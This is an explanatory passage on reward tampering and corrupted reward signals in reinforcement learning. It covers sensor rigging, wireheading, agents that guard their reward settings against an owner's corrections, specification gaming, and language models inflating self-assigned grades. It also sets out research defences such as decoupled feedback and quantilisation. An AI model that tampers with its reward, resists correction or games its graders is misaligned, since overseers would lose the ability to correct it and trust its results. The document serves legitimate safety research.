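In their model, a person looks at the state of the world $s$ and gives it the reward that her true utility function assigns. A sensor passes this on, and the agent's actions may have distorted the sensor. The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B$ predicts what will happen, so $B(s\mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability that reward $r$ then arrives, distortions included. $C(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is the true utility function. Adding up $C(u)$ over all the functions with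 $u(s)=r$ gives $C(r\mid s)$, the probability of reward $r$ if the sensor is honest. The value of an action is

$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\sum_{u}u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r)$$

Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent that treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function would, without further changes, behave exactly like one that maximises reward. Once it receives reward $r$ in state $s$, it considers only utility functions with $u(s)=r$ possible, so the state's expected utility is $r$.

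Their chess example shows how this goes wrong. The agent can reach a neutral position, worth 0, or lose the game. It gives probability 2/3 to the true utility function, on which a loss is worth −1, and 1/3 to a function on which a loss is worth +1. It can also set its sensor to report 1 whatever happens. If it loses and the sensor reports 1, only the second function fits the evidence, so the agent concludes that losing was the goal and assigns the loss a utility of 1.

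Everitt and Hutter prevent this with a constraint. The agent may take an action only if, for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ that the action might lead to,

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

In other words, the rewards it expects to receive must be the ones an honest sensor would deliver. After losing with the rigged sensor, the agent expects a reward of 1 with certainty, while an honest sensor would deliver it with probability only 1/3. The constraint rules the action out. For the remaining actions, the reward drops out of the formula:

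$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

Losing honestly is now worth $\frac23\times(-1)+\frac13\times1=-\frac13$, and the neutral position is worth 0, so the agent tries not to lose. It can still learn from the rewards it receives. Any action that satisfies the constraint also satisfies Armstrong's principle, which applies to the agent's expected beliefs, so what it observes can still surprise it.

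Everitt and Hutter also ran a small experiment with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor settings: honest, reversed in sign, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. Rewards ran from −3 to 3, there were ten candidate utility functions, and the agent could go straight to any state. An agent that maximised reward always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent's constraint left it, in most cases, only states with an honest sensor. Since the agent faced a single choice with known consequences, the experiment mainly confirms that the algebra works. It doesn't test whether an agent that has to learn about its sensor would still choose states where the sensor is honest.

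Under this constraint, designers don't have to list the actions that count as tampering, but they do have to supply a $C(u)$ that agrees with $B$ wherever the sensor doesn't distort the reward. Everitt and Hutter suggest finding a few states where the designers are sure nothing is distorted and solving for $C(u)$ from the rewards the agent predicts there. With $n$ candidate functions and $k$ possible rewards, this takes at least $n/k$ such states. In the experiment, two well-chosen states were enough for ten functions and seven rewards. Nobody knows how to do the same for a very large class of functions.

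One candidate utility function assigns each state whatever reward the sensor reports in it. No reward can count as evidence against this function, whether or not the sensor is accurate, and an agent that believed it would rig the sensor. It's the utility-function version of Cohen's proximal model. Designers can rule it out by allowing only functions that ignore the state of the sensor, but then they have to know which part of the agent's representation is the sensor. Everitt and Hutter had hoped to avoid this, because that part may be very hard to find in a neural network. They also suggest that functions that depend on the sensor might start with so little probability that they never matter.

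The proof covers one action followed by one reward. The constraint removes the agent's incentive to tamper but doesn't rule out tampering by accident or by someone else. In the neutral position, for example, a sensor stuck at 0 satisfies the constraint, because both candidate functions predict 0 there.

### Judging the future by today's function

Even a correct utility function has to sit somewhere in the agent's memory, where the agent might change it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* considers an agent whose reward function has adjustable settings, written $\Theta_t$ at step $t$. An ordinary agent plans to collect the rewards that its future settings will produce. The proposal is to score the future by the settings in force now, at step $k$:

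$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\quad\text{becomes}\quad\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Suppose a robot's settings assign each state of the world a reward of 1 per clean tile, and the robot could change this to 1,000. If it judges the change by its current settings, the robot has no reason to make it, because the change produces no extra clean tiles. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this way of judging changes in 2007 for programs that can rewrite all of their own code. Hibbard proved a similar result for utility functions. His agent never rewrites its own function if it discounts the future at a constant rate, nothing in the environment can read or alter its program, and it changes itself only for a strict improvement.

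Owners, however, sometimes need to correct a function they got wrong. The same paper illustrates this with a grid world in which the agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. By mistake, its settings start out rewarding rocks and penalising diamonds. A user in the grid corrects the settings if the agent comes to her, and the agent can also flip them itself at two tiles.

| How the agent plans | What it does about the settings | What it gathers |
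|---|---|---|
| It maximises whatever reward will arrive | Makes both rocks and diamonds pay | Rocks and diamonds |
| It uses today's settings, and expects new settings to change its later actions | Avoids the user and the tiles | Rocks |
| It uses today's settings, and plans as if they would govern all its later actions | Leaves the tiles alone and doesn't avoid the user | Diamonds |

An agent of the second kind protects its settings from accidents, but also from changes by its owner. An agent of the third kind can be corrected because it plans on a false assumption. It gathers diamonds only because the user happens to be on its way. If she stood in a far corner, it would have no reason to go to her and would keep gathering rocks.

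An agent that tried to learn what the user really wants would consult her as soon as it could. This agent is close to Dewey's, and its designers would also have to specify how what the user says relates to what she wants. The paper adds that an agent strongly motivated to find out might interrogate her by force.

All of this assumes that the settings affect the world only through the agent's actions. If people can read the settings, the agent may gain by changing them, for example to convince a business partner that it will cooperate. The paper also leaves open how to write a good reward function, which matters because an agent that judges everything by a bad one will protect it just as carefully.

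### AIXI with any continuous utility function

Wyeth and Hutter put utility functions into the theory of AIXI itself. Percepts need contain no reward. A utility function $u$ gives a number, zero or higher, to every history, including those that stop after finitely many steps and those that never end. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ is the average utility over the histories that the two produce together:

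$$V^{\pi}_{\nu,u}=\int u\,dP_{\nu^\pi}$$

AIXI then follows the policy with the highest value in the universal mixture. A discounted sum of rewards is one possible choice of $u$. Wyeth and Hutter say their framework also includes earlier proposals, such as those of Hibbard and Mennen, and the knowledge-seeking agents.

The utility function has to be continuous, which means that far enough into any endless history, later events can change the utility only slightly. Discounted rewards meet this condition. With a discount factor of 0.9, all rewards after step 100 together make up less than 0.003% of the maximum total.

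Wyeth and Hutter give an example of what can go wrong when the utility function isn't continuous. An agent can press a button at any step. If it first presses at step $t$, it gets utility $1-1/t$, and nothing after that. Pressing at step 2 gives 0.5, at step 10 gives 0.9, and at step 100 gives 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so no policy is best. The utility function isn't continuous because an agent that has already waited a million steps might still end up with 0 or with almost 1. If the utility from pressing also shrank by a tenth at each step, the function would be continuous, and the best time to press would be step 4.

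Continuity guarantees that a best policy exists, but it excludes some reasonable goals. For example, "the vase never breaks" scores 1 if the vase survives forever and 0 otherwise. This function isn't continuous, because the vase can still break however long it has survived. A best policy exists for this goal anyway, so continuity is stricter than necessary here. Designers can make the function continuous by shrinking the penalty for later breakages, for instance to $0.9^t$ for a breakage at step $t$. By step 50, though, the penalty is only about 0.005, so the agent has little reason to be careful.

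### Scoring a history that stops

Some of the programs AIXI uses to predict its percepts stop producing output, so the probabilities of its possible next percepts add up to less than 1. Summing rewards in effect counts the missing percepts as 0, but a general utility function has no such default. Its designers have to decide whether the missing probability represents death or ignorance. If they choose death, they have to assign a utility to every history that ends early, while ignorance requires a rule for choosing actions when some probabilities are unknown.

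Wyeth and Hutter take the rule from the theory of imprecise probability. They consider every ordinary probability distribution $p$ that gives each event at least as much probability as the agent's own prediction does, and call this set the core. The agent then uses the distribution that is worst for it:

$$\min_{p\,\in\,\mathrm{Core}(\nu)}\int u\,dp$$

This minimum equals the Choquet integral, a way of averaging that still works when probabilities don't add up to 1.

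Suppose a robot's task ends with its next picture. The robot assigns probability 0.6 to seeing a clean floor, which has utility 1, and 0.3 to seeing a dirty one, which has utility 0.2, leaving 0.1 unassigned.

| Treatment of the missing 0.1 | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Death, which the designers score at 0.5 | 0.6 + 0.06 + 0.05 | 0.71 |
| Ignorance, with the worst outcome assumed | 0.6 + 0.06 + 0.02 | 0.68 |
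| Scaling the other two up to a total of 1 | (0.6 + 0.06) / 0.9 | 0.73 |

The death reading gives designers more freedom. They can score a breakdown after the work is finished at 1 and a breakdown on the stairs at 0. They can always reproduce the ignorance reading by giving each early ending the score of the worst way the history might have continued. The reverse isn't possible, since no version of the worst-case rule gives 0.71 here. The worst outcome has a utility of 0.2, but the designers scored death at 0.5.

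The ignorance reading is easier to compute. No program can calculate AIXI's probabilities exactly, but a program can approach them from below by running more hypotheses for longer. Suppose it has found a probability of 0.5 for the clean floor and none yet for the dirty one. Under the ignorance reading, the estimate is $0.5+0.5\times0.2=0.6$, and it later rises to 0.68. This estimate never falls, because each new piece of probability replaces a worst case with something at least as good. Under the death reading, the estimate is $0.5+0.5\times0.5=0.75$, and it later drops to 0.71.

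Wyeth and Hutter prove the general result that if a utility function is continuous and a program can approach it from below, then under the ignorance reading a program can also approach the value of the best policy from below. Under the death reading this can fail, for example when rewards may be negative. There is no way to tell how close the program has come, so nobody can run AIXI this way. The known method for approximating AIXI needs only a weaker property, so the result doesn't directly improve that method, but it may help to show that a version of AIXI with limited computing time approaches the ideal.

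Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory, but it shows that the delivery claim is optional, since an agent as general as AIXI can have a well-defined goal and a best policy without ever receiving a reward. The analysis doesn't help anyone choose $u$, because the mathematics applies equally well whether $u$ counts days with a clean picture or days with a clean floor.

### When the agent's model changes

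A function of histories has the advantage over a function of the world that its meaning is fixed. The designers know what "the camera showed a clean floor" refers to, and nothing the agent learns will change that. A function computed from the agent's model is harder to fool, but the agent keeps revising the model. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), also by Hibbard, notes that such a function must take the entire history as input, because the model itself depends on the entire history.

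*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* gives a simple example in which one model stores 90% confidence in one state over another as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model stores the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). If the first number used to stand for a clean floor, a utility function that reads it will now favour dirty floors. An agent that foresees this has a reason to keep its old model, or to adjust its utility function whenever the model changes. An agent that plans as if its model will stay the same has no such reason, but someone still has to make sure that the function reads the new model correctly.

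More serious changes alter what the model contains. A robot's model might begin with one variable per room, clean or dirty, and later represent dust, grease and bacteria on every tile. The designers' specification must then be matched to the new variables, and several combinations of them may fit it equally well. Everitt and Hutter list this problem, ontology identification, among the questions their work leaves open.

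The agent's model must also represent what the designers care about. If the agent learns by predicting its observations, its model will do this only if those things sometimes affect what the agent observes. In another of the paper's grid worlds, the agent can cover parts of its view with false pictures of diamonds. Adding a fifth picture makes them all fall off, so the locations of the real diamonds can still affect later observations, and a good model keeps track of them. If the pictures could never come off, the real diamonds would not affect any future observation, and the model could omit them without predicting any worse.

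Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* describes the basic worry about all such designs: the machine will act as it was programmed to, and the program may fit its designers' intentions poorly. An owner who sends rewards can react to a result she never imagined, but a designer who writes a utility function has to assign that result a single number in advance. Agents that learn their goal let the owner give feedback again, through answers, corrections or rewards treated as evidence. Their designers must then decide how far to trust that feedback in every situation the agent might bring about.

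## When the reward that arrives is not the true one

An agent can't learn how far to trust its rewards by collecting more of them. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a precise version of this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Hutter and Legg, who had made the case for the reward channel, were coauthors. The paper also describes how to limit the damage, either by giving the agent better feedback or by stopping it from always choosing the highest reward.

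### True reward and observed reward

In one of the paper's examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. The robot's environment is a Markov decision process, which has a fixed set of states and in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The robot always knows which state it is in.

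Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, which is what the designers want counted. A corruption function $C$ turns this into the observed reward, which is the number the robot receives:

$$\hat R(s)=C_s(\dot R(s))$$

$C$ leaves the number unchanged in the kitchen but turns every number into 1 in the shower. This model can therefore represent a reward as wrong, which AIXI's formula cannot. The accuracy claim is the special case in which $C$ never changes anything.

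Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than it would by following the best policy for the world it is in. If baking cakes has a true reward of 0.8 per step and showering has 0, a robot that showers for 100 steps has a regret of 80. Its worst-case regret is its highest regret across all the worlds the designers consider possible.

The same model covers bugs and badly chosen rewards. In a boat racing game, a program learned to circle a small lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned a high score even though it lost every race. Ordinary noise is a milder problem, because a noisy sensor that is right on average becomes informative after enough readings. More readings don't help with the shower sensor, because it gives the same wrong reading every time.

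### The mirror world

The no-free-lunch theorem applies when every true reward and every corruption function is possible. Any policy's worst-case regret is then at least half the greatest regret that any policy could have.

Suppose the robot can shower, with an observed reward of 1, or bake cakes, with an observed reward of 0.8. These two worlds both fit what it observes:

| | Shower | Cakes |
|---|---|---|
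| Observed reward in both worlds | 1 | 0.8 |
| True reward in the first world | 0 | 0.8 |
| True reward in the mirror world | 1 | 0.2 |

In the first world, the shower sensor is stuck at 1 and the cake sensor works. In the mirror world, the shower's true reward is 1, and the cake sensor reports 0.8 for a true reward of 0.2. If the robot spends a fraction $f$ of its time in the shower, its regret per step is $0.8f$ in the first world and $0.8(1-f)$ in the mirror world. The two add up to 0.8, so at least one is 0.4 or more.

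The general proof constructs such a mirror for any world. Take a world $\mu$ with true reward $\dot R$ and corruption function $C$. Its mirror $\mu^-$ has the same states and actions, but it reverses the true reward, and its sensor undoes the reversal:

$$\dot R^-(s)=1-\dot R(s),\qquad C_s^-(x)=C_s(1-x)$$

The observed reward is therefore the same in both worlds:

$$C_s^-(\dot R^-(s))=C_s\big(1-(1-\dot R(s))\big)=C_s(\dot R(s))$$

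A policy chooses actions based on what the agent has observed, so it behaves identically in $\mu$ and $\mu^-$. At each step, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so if its expected total true reward over $t$ steps is $G$ in $\mu$, it is $t-G$ in $\mu^-$.

Let $M$ be the most that any policy can expect in $\mu$, and $m$ the least. The policy that does worst in $\mu$ does best in the mirror, where it expects $t-m$. The agent's regret is then

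$$M-G\ \text{ in }\mu,\qquad (t-m)-(t-G)=G-m\ \text{ in }\mu^-$$

These add up to $M-m$ for any $G$, so at least one is $\frac12(M-m)$ or more. The greatest regret that any policy can have in $\mu$ is $M-m$. The theorem follows by choosing the world in which $M-m$ is largest.

In the example, a robot that divides its time evenly has a regret of exactly 0.4 per step in both worlds. It can divide its time this way without looking at its rewards.

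The theorem allows every corruption function and concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that a robot will do badly in an ordinary house. One such function describes a sensor that works in the hall, reverses the reward in the kitchen and sticks at 0.3 on the stairs. If every corruption function is possible, observed reward has no connection with true reward, and Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising. Designers who think reversed sensors are rare can give mirror worlds a low weight instead of planning for the worst case.

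AIXI's preference for simple programs would somewhat favor the world with an accurate sensor over the one with a reversed sensor, because describing the reversal takes extra bits. But both worlds predict the same observations, so the ratio between their weights never changes while the robot runs. Designers can't use rewards to confirm that the sensor is accurate, so they need some knowledge of it from another source.

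### Safe states and a limit on corruption

Everitt and colleagues assumed that designers can guarantee some safe states, such as the laboratory, where the observed reward is always correct, and that at most $q$ of the remaining risky states are corrupt. They had first considered assuming that the observed reward is always close to the true one, but all their examples violate this.

Further assumptions make the environment easy. The agent can reach any state from any other and stay there, and high true rewards are common. For example, at least half of the risky states have a true reward of at least 0.5, and at least a tenth have 0.9 or more.

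Even so, two sensible-looking Bayesian agents can fail. Both start with probabilities for the possible worlds and update them as observations arrive. One maximises expected observed reward. The other maximises expected true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence, much like the value learners that Everitt and Hutter designed to avoid wireheading. With only two of $n$ risky states corrupt, each agent can lose $1-1/n$ per step in the long run, which is nearly all the available reward when $n$ is large.

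To see why, suppose ten rooms have observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The first agent explores them all and settles in the room that shows 1. In one of the possible worlds, that room's true reward is 0.1, and the room that shows 0.1 has a true reward of 1. The agent then gets 0.9 less than it could at every step.

The second agent might distrust a perfect score and prefer the room that shows 0.9. But in another possible world, that room is really worth 0.1 and the one showing 0.1 is worth 1. Whichever room the agent settles in, two faulty sensors are enough to make it the wrong one. The safe states don't help in this construction, because they all have the same low reward and the agent learns nothing about the other rooms from them.

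The second agent still makes the best choice by its own beliefs, and it will do well on average if those beliefs match how sensors really fail. But the result shows that treating reward as evidence, even with a guarantee that few sensors are faulty, does not protect an agent in every case.

### Feedback about one state from another

The robot learns the reward for showering only while it is in the shower, where its sensor fails. Decoupled feedback removes this restriction. In state $s$, the agent receives the name of a randomly chosen state $s'$ and a report $\hat R_s(s')$ of its reward. The report is blank if $s$ offers no information about $s'$. For example, the robot's owner might tell it the reward for showering while it is in the kitchen.

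Everitt and colleagues assume that at most $q$ states are corrupt, meaning that reports the agent receives while in those states may be wrong. The agent can then learn every true reward if it can receive reports about each state from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states. Of $2q+1$ reports from different states, at most $q$ are wrong, so the majority is right. For example, if at most one room is corrupt, and the robot is told in the shower that showering is worth 1 but is told in both the kitchen and the hall that it is worth 0, the robot can conclude that showering is worth 0.

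Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and at most one of two states is corrupt. A robot with ordinary feedback, which covers only the state it is in, sees 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. It can rule out only that the true rewards are 1 in the first and 0 in the second, since both readings would then be wrong. If the robot instead receives feedback on both states wherever it is, and gets "0 in the first, 1 in the second" each time, those must be the true rewards, because any others would make both states corrupt.

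Once the true rewards are known, the evidence-based agent's average regret falls towards zero. This may take a long time. For an agent that explores at random, the proof bounds the expected learning time by

$$4D\,|\mathcal A|^{2D}\,|\mathcal S|^3$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states, $|\mathcal A|$ the number of actions and $D$ the expected travel time between the two states furthest apart. With ten states, four actions and $D=5$, this comes to about 21 billion steps. A robot that planned its exploration would need far fewer.

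The assumption about errors is reasonable for a sensor that fails in steam, but not for an owner who wrongly believes that showers are good for robots. She will say so in every room, so the majority vote will be wrong too. The no-free-lunch theorem also applies here, since reports that all agree may all be wrong in the same way.

### Actions, stories and careful evaluations

Several existing methods, including inverse reinforcement learning, supply some form of decoupled feedback. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework from 2016, a person and a machine share an environment. Both try to maximise the person's reward function, but the machine has to infer it from what the person does.

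An agent can also learn values from stories, which describe events and how people judge them. The paper considers a version of semi-supervised reinforcement learning in which the agent occasionally receives a careful human evaluation of a situation.

| Feedback | Where the robot can learn about the shower | Does it meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | Only in the shower | Only if no state is corrupt |
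| Inverse reinforcement learning, cooperative or not | In states a few steps from the shower | Often not |
| Stories | Wherever it can hear a story | Yes, if stories are widely available |
| Semi-supervised evaluation | In the laboratory, among other places | Yes, if the laboratory is safe |

Some researchers had argued that a cooperative agent would be immune, because it uses observations only as evidence and has no reason to corrupt them. Everitt and colleagues answered with a counterexample that has two states, which could be a kitchen and a bathroom. The robot can go to either room, or wait and let its owner push it.

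Whenever the robot waits in the bathroom, it sees her push as if to keep it there, but half the time it ends up in the kitchen. Perhaps she wants it in the bathroom and manages to keep it there only half the time. Or perhaps she wants it in the kitchen, her pushes succeed half the time, and the camera misreads them in the steam. Both explanations predict the same observations. The robot learns nothing by waiting in the kitchen, because it stays there whatever she does.

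If the robot considers a working camera more likely than a faulty one, it will move into the bathroom permanently, and if the camera is faulty, it will have the maximum regret. This example is more contrived than the shower example, so cooperative agents may be less vulnerable than ordinary ones. In the shorter conference version, Everitt and colleagues use the same example against inverse reinforcement learning in general.

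The favourable result for stories and evaluations applies only to faults in the agent's senses. Stories can be biased, and a robot is unlikely to learn from them how much its owner minds a wet bathroom floor. Even a careful evaluator may be wrong about things she can't see. Everitt and colleagues expect agents that combine several sources to be safest. They point out that people learn values from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgements.

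### Asking about an action the agent doesn't take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a later design that separates feedback from action within a single state. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It takes one, asks a person whether they approve of the other, and learns only from the answer.

Suppose a robot can either clean or press a button that adds 10 to the next rating it receives. Its owner rates cleaning at 1 and pressing the button at 0. An ordinary learner receives a rating for the action it takes, so it gets 1 for cleaning and 10 for pressing, and it learns to press.

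A decoupled learner that presses half the time gets the extra 10 on half its questions, whichever action it asks about. Its ratings average 6 for cleaning and 5 for pressing. Cleaning is still ahead by 1, so the robot learns to clean. Uesato and colleagues prove that, for this kind of tampering, the expected change to the policy is the same as without tampering. In a three-dimensional simulation, their agents avoided tampering and still did the task well, while standard learners tampered.

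The proof requires tampering to shift all ratings by the same amount. If the robot could persuade its owner that pressing buttons was admirable, only the rating for pressing would rise, and the guarantee would fail. The owner must also know the environment well enough to judge an action by its long-term consequences. Under these assumptions, she doesn't have to recognise tampering when it happens.

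### Language models and a verified record

These guarantees assume that an agent that gets the better feedback will use it. Nik Khah (2026) tested this with language models in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*. The models read the log of a game with two buttons, one of which pays a point each round. After round 4, the payouts may have swapped, and the scorekeeper may have begun reporting the opposite of every result. A swap with an honest scorekeeper produces the same log as a lying scorekeeper without a swap, as in the mirror-world proof.

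The model has to classify the scorekeeper as honest or dishonest after seeing one extra line, which gives the independently verified result of a single round. Once a scorekeeper starts lying, they lie in every later round, so that line is enough to determine the answer.

The three large models caught a lying scorekeeper in 93% to 100% of cases, but they did much worse with honest ones. When nothing had changed and the record agreed with the report, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters called the scorekeeper a liar 38% of the time, and a Llama model with 70 billion did so 26% of the time. When the payouts had swapped, these figures rose to 58% and 48%. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters made fewer such errors, 16% when nothing had changed and 24% when the payouts had swapped.

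For the Qwen models, the error rate depended heavily on whether the record covered round 5 or round 6, even though the round does not affect the correct answer. Nik Khah treats the 38% as the most reliable of the four figures for the two larger models, because the other three are doubtful if he strictly applies the rules he set in advance for interpreting the results.

All three are open models from 2024, and they had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning. A current model that could work through the log would probably do much better. Still, the experiment is a reason to check whether a system uses verified feedback before relying on a theorem that assumes it does.

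### Choosing at random among good options

When designers can't arrange better feedback, they can use quantilisation, an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor that needs only the ordinary reward. In Everitt and colleagues' paper, the agent has nobody to imitate, unlike in the version Cohen discussed. It visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, picks one at random and stays there.

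Suppose a building has 100 rooms, at most one is corrupt, and high rewards are as common as in the easy environments above. With $\delta=0.9$, at least ten rooms qualify. At worst, one of the ten is corrupt and has a true reward of 0, and the other nine have a true reward of exactly 0.9. The robot's expected true reward is then $0.9\times0.9=0.81$ per step, so its regret is at most 0.19, compared with as much as 0.99 for the agents that settled on a favourite room.

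In general, with $q$ corrupt states out of $|\mathcal S|$, the regret per step is at most

$$1-\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)|\mathcal S|}\right)$$

A higher threshold improves the rooms on the list but shortens it, so a corrupt room makes up a larger share. The best compromise is $\delta=1-\sqrt{q/|\mathcal S|}$, which limits the regret to

$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|\mathcal S|}\right)^2$$

This is about 0.06 if one state in a thousand is corrupt, but 0.75 if a quarter of them are.

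Randomness helps because a corrupt state is often the one a maximiser prefers. A maximising robot heads for a room where the sensor is stuck at 1, wherever that room is, while a quantiliser is no more likely to pick it than any other room on the list. Choosing actions at random wouldn't have the same effect. In another of the paper's examples, one action leads to an honest state worth slightly less than 1, and many others lead to a corrupt state that shows 1 but is worth 0. An agent that acts at random spends most of its time in the corrupt state. A quantiliser chooses at random between the two states, so it gets the honest one half the time.

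In most real tasks, an agent can't earn its reward by staying in one place, so it has to choose among policies. These policies must get their rewards from different states, since otherwise a hundred of them might all lead to the shower. Everitt and colleagues give a general version with a weaker guarantee, but it requires estimating the value of every fixed policy, and they call it unsuitable for practical use. They are more hopeful about cases like the boat race. Circling the lagoon scored only about 20% more than winning, so a slightly lower threshold would include many ways of winning.

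*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the idea of stopping short of the maximum. It studies how the true reward changes as a system works harder to maximise a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that reward. Under mild conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction once. If it peaks, optimising the proxy past that point lowers it, but finding the peak requires some information about the true reward.

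Restricting the agent's choice of policies could also help. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two 2022 theorems by Joar Skalse and colleagues, who call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. When an agent can choose from a large enough range of policies, such as all randomised ones, an unhackable proxy must either give all policies the same value or rank them exactly as the true reward does. For a finite set of policies, other unhackable proxies exist under a mild condition, but the theorem doesn't show how to find one without knowing the true reward.

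### The grid experiments

Everitt and colleagues tested quantilisation on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. There were one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles had 0.1. Each agent ran 100 times for a million steps. The table gives the average true reward.

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
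|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, $\delta=0.2$ | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, $\delta=0.5$ | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, $\delta=0.8$ | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns how good each action is in each state, spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. Its observed reward averaged about 0.92, so nobody watching that number would have noticed a problem. The softmax variant, which chooses actions with some randomness, did little better.

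With four goal tiles, the quantiliser got most of the available true reward on average. Its results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.35, because in each run it could settle on either a goal tile or the corrupt one. The owner of a single robot could therefore get much less true reward than the average.

The results with one goal tile are harder to understand. Only the goal tile and the corrupt tile show a reward of at least 0.2, so choosing evenly between them should give an average true reward of about 0.45 at all three thresholds. At $\delta=0.8$ the average was 0.049, so the agent chose the corrupt tile far more often than the goal. Everitt and colleagues don't explain this. High-reward tiles were also much rarer than the guarantee requires, so both the good and the bad results were obtained outside the theorem's conditions.

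### Corruption that stands out

A robot could also look for faulty sensors directly, if it knew something about the true reward. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) assumes that the true reward is smooth, meaning that nearby states have similar rewards:

$$|\dot R(s)-\dot R(s')|\le L\,d(s,s')$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two states and $L$ is the largest change in reward allowed per unit of distance, so a corrupt state appears as a spike in the observed reward. If $L$ is 0.1 per tile, and the observed reward is 1 at the shower but 0.2 on the tiles beside it, at least one of those readings must be wrong.

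In two small grid worlds, a standard learning algorithm went straight to a corner where the reward was corrupt. Its average observed reward was 73, but its true reward was 48. The algorithm that checked for spikes in the reward earned 64 by both measures, the highest true reward possible. It needed about twice as many episodes as a learner that was given the true reward.

The method relies on corrupted rewards changing more abruptly from one state to the next than true rewards do. But true rewards can also change abruptly, as when a vase breaks and its value drops as sharply as a faulty reading. Corruption can also be gradual, as when a sensor's readings drift upwards from the hall to the bathroom, which leaves no spike to detect.

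### Errors that strike at random

Corruption is much easier to handle when it occurs at random times. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, Maity and Mitra (2025) let an adversary replace each reward with probability $\varepsilon$, which must be below one half. The false reward can be any number, however large. Most of the rewards for each state and action are still true, so their algorithm can discard the extreme ones and average the rest.

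After $T$ steps, the error in its estimates of each action's value has two parts, one of order $1/\sqrt T$ and one of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. The first disappears with experience, but the second remains, and Maity and Mitra prove that no algorithm can avoid an error of that order. Reducing the share of false rewards a hundredfold makes this second part only ten times smaller. Such a method doesn't help the shower robot, because all its readings in the shower are false and there are no true ones to average.

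Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat the automatic checkers used in training language models as random channels of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. A checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but it accepts wrong answers at a rate $\rho_0$ and rejects correct ones at a rate $\rho_1$. If designers know both rates, they can replace each observed reward $\hat r$ with

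$$\frac{\hat r-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}$$

With $\rho_0=0.1$ and $\rho_1=0.2$, an observed 1 counts as about 1.29 and an observed 0 as about −0.14. On average, a correct answer then earns $0.8\times1.29-0.2\times0.14$, or about 1, and a wrong answer earns 0. The individual corrected rewards fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but their averages equal the true rewards. Cai and colleagues give a second correction that needs only $\rho_1$, and they found it more stable when the checker made many errors. Both corrections improved training on reasoning tasks.

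The correction works as long as the error rates stay the same while the model learns. They may change, because a model that finds a kind of wrong answer the checker accepts will earn reward for producing more of them. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) examines an extreme case, in which models grade their own work. The models inflated their grades when the grades determined their reward. Every condition used the same self-evaluation procedure, so control over the reward was the likely cause. A correction based on the error rates at the start of training would be out of date once the grades began to rise.

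## When the agent sees its reward only some of the time

Even when every step has a correct, undistorted reward, that reward may not always reach the agent. In this case, only the delivery claim fails. For example, an accurate sensor may lose power, or an owner who judges her cleaning robot perfectly may go out. The robot sees no reward while she is away, although she cares about the floor as much as ever.

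### What one look is worth

The robot that chose between scrubbing and resting shows how much an agent can lose by not seeing a reward. With a weight of 0.75 on environment A, where scrubbing is rewarded, its expected total reward over two steps was 1.55 if it learned from its first reward and 1.50 if it ignored it. A robot that can't see its first reward can't learn from it, so its expected total is 1.50. Seeing the reward is therefore worth 0.05, and the robot should be willing to give up any smaller amount of reward to see it.

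The whole gain comes from environment B, which has a probability of 0.25. A robot that has seen a 0 there can rest and earn 0.2 instead of scrubbing for nothing. If the robot has $n$ steps, a look at the first reward helps at all the later ones, so it is worth

$$0.25\times0.2\times(n-1)=0.05\,(n-1)$$

With 101 steps, the same look is worth 5. A look at the last reward is worth nothing, because the robot has no decisions left.

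When the robot's weight on A is only 0.15, hiding the reward changes what it does. If it can see the reward, scrubbing first is worth 0.47 over two steps because it can learn from the result. If it can't, its best plan is to rest twice for 0.4, so it never scrubs. Seeing the reward is therefore worth 0.07.

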